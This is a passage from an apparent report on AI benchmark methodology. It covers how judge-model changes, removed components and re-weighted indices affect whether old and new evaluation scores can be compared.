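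Zhang and Yang settled on these limits after seeing some of their own data, so the limits remain a proposal. In a later test on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the rule detected a general shift towards strictness on 48 anchors, and a larger set confirmed it. But the small audit badly underestimated the effect of that shift, since the two versions put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the larger set.

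### Comparing new scores with old ones

Suspending a component changes the totals even if no system has changed. For example, removing the probe from the honesty composite lowered A's total from 77.0 to 75.5. If a new version of A then scores 76.5 on the revised composite, it has improved by 1 point on the same components, although comparing it with the old 77.0 would suggest a decline.

The group should therefore recalculate every earlier total without the probe and publish both series for a while. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark that regularly replaces its questions, makes a similar comparison using only the models in every edition. Their average score was about 1.2% lower on the latest questions than on the original ones, which indicates that the questions had become harder.

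A high correlation between editions doesn't show that old and new totals are interchangeable. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates the quality of benchmarks, re-estimated its weights in June 2026. No weight moved by more than 1.8 percentage points, and for benchmarks in both editions, the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.986. This is good evidence that the ratings kept roughly the same order, but adding the same amount to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

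Replacing a judge is harder to adjust for than removing one. In Zhang and Yang's study, a formula that converted old scores into new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed. Averages over many items are easier to convert, but a change like Gemma's would still move weak and strong systems in opposite directions. Evaluators should keep every system's answers so that the new judge can regrade them. If the answers no longer exist, evaluators should start a new series instead of joining the new scores to the old ones.
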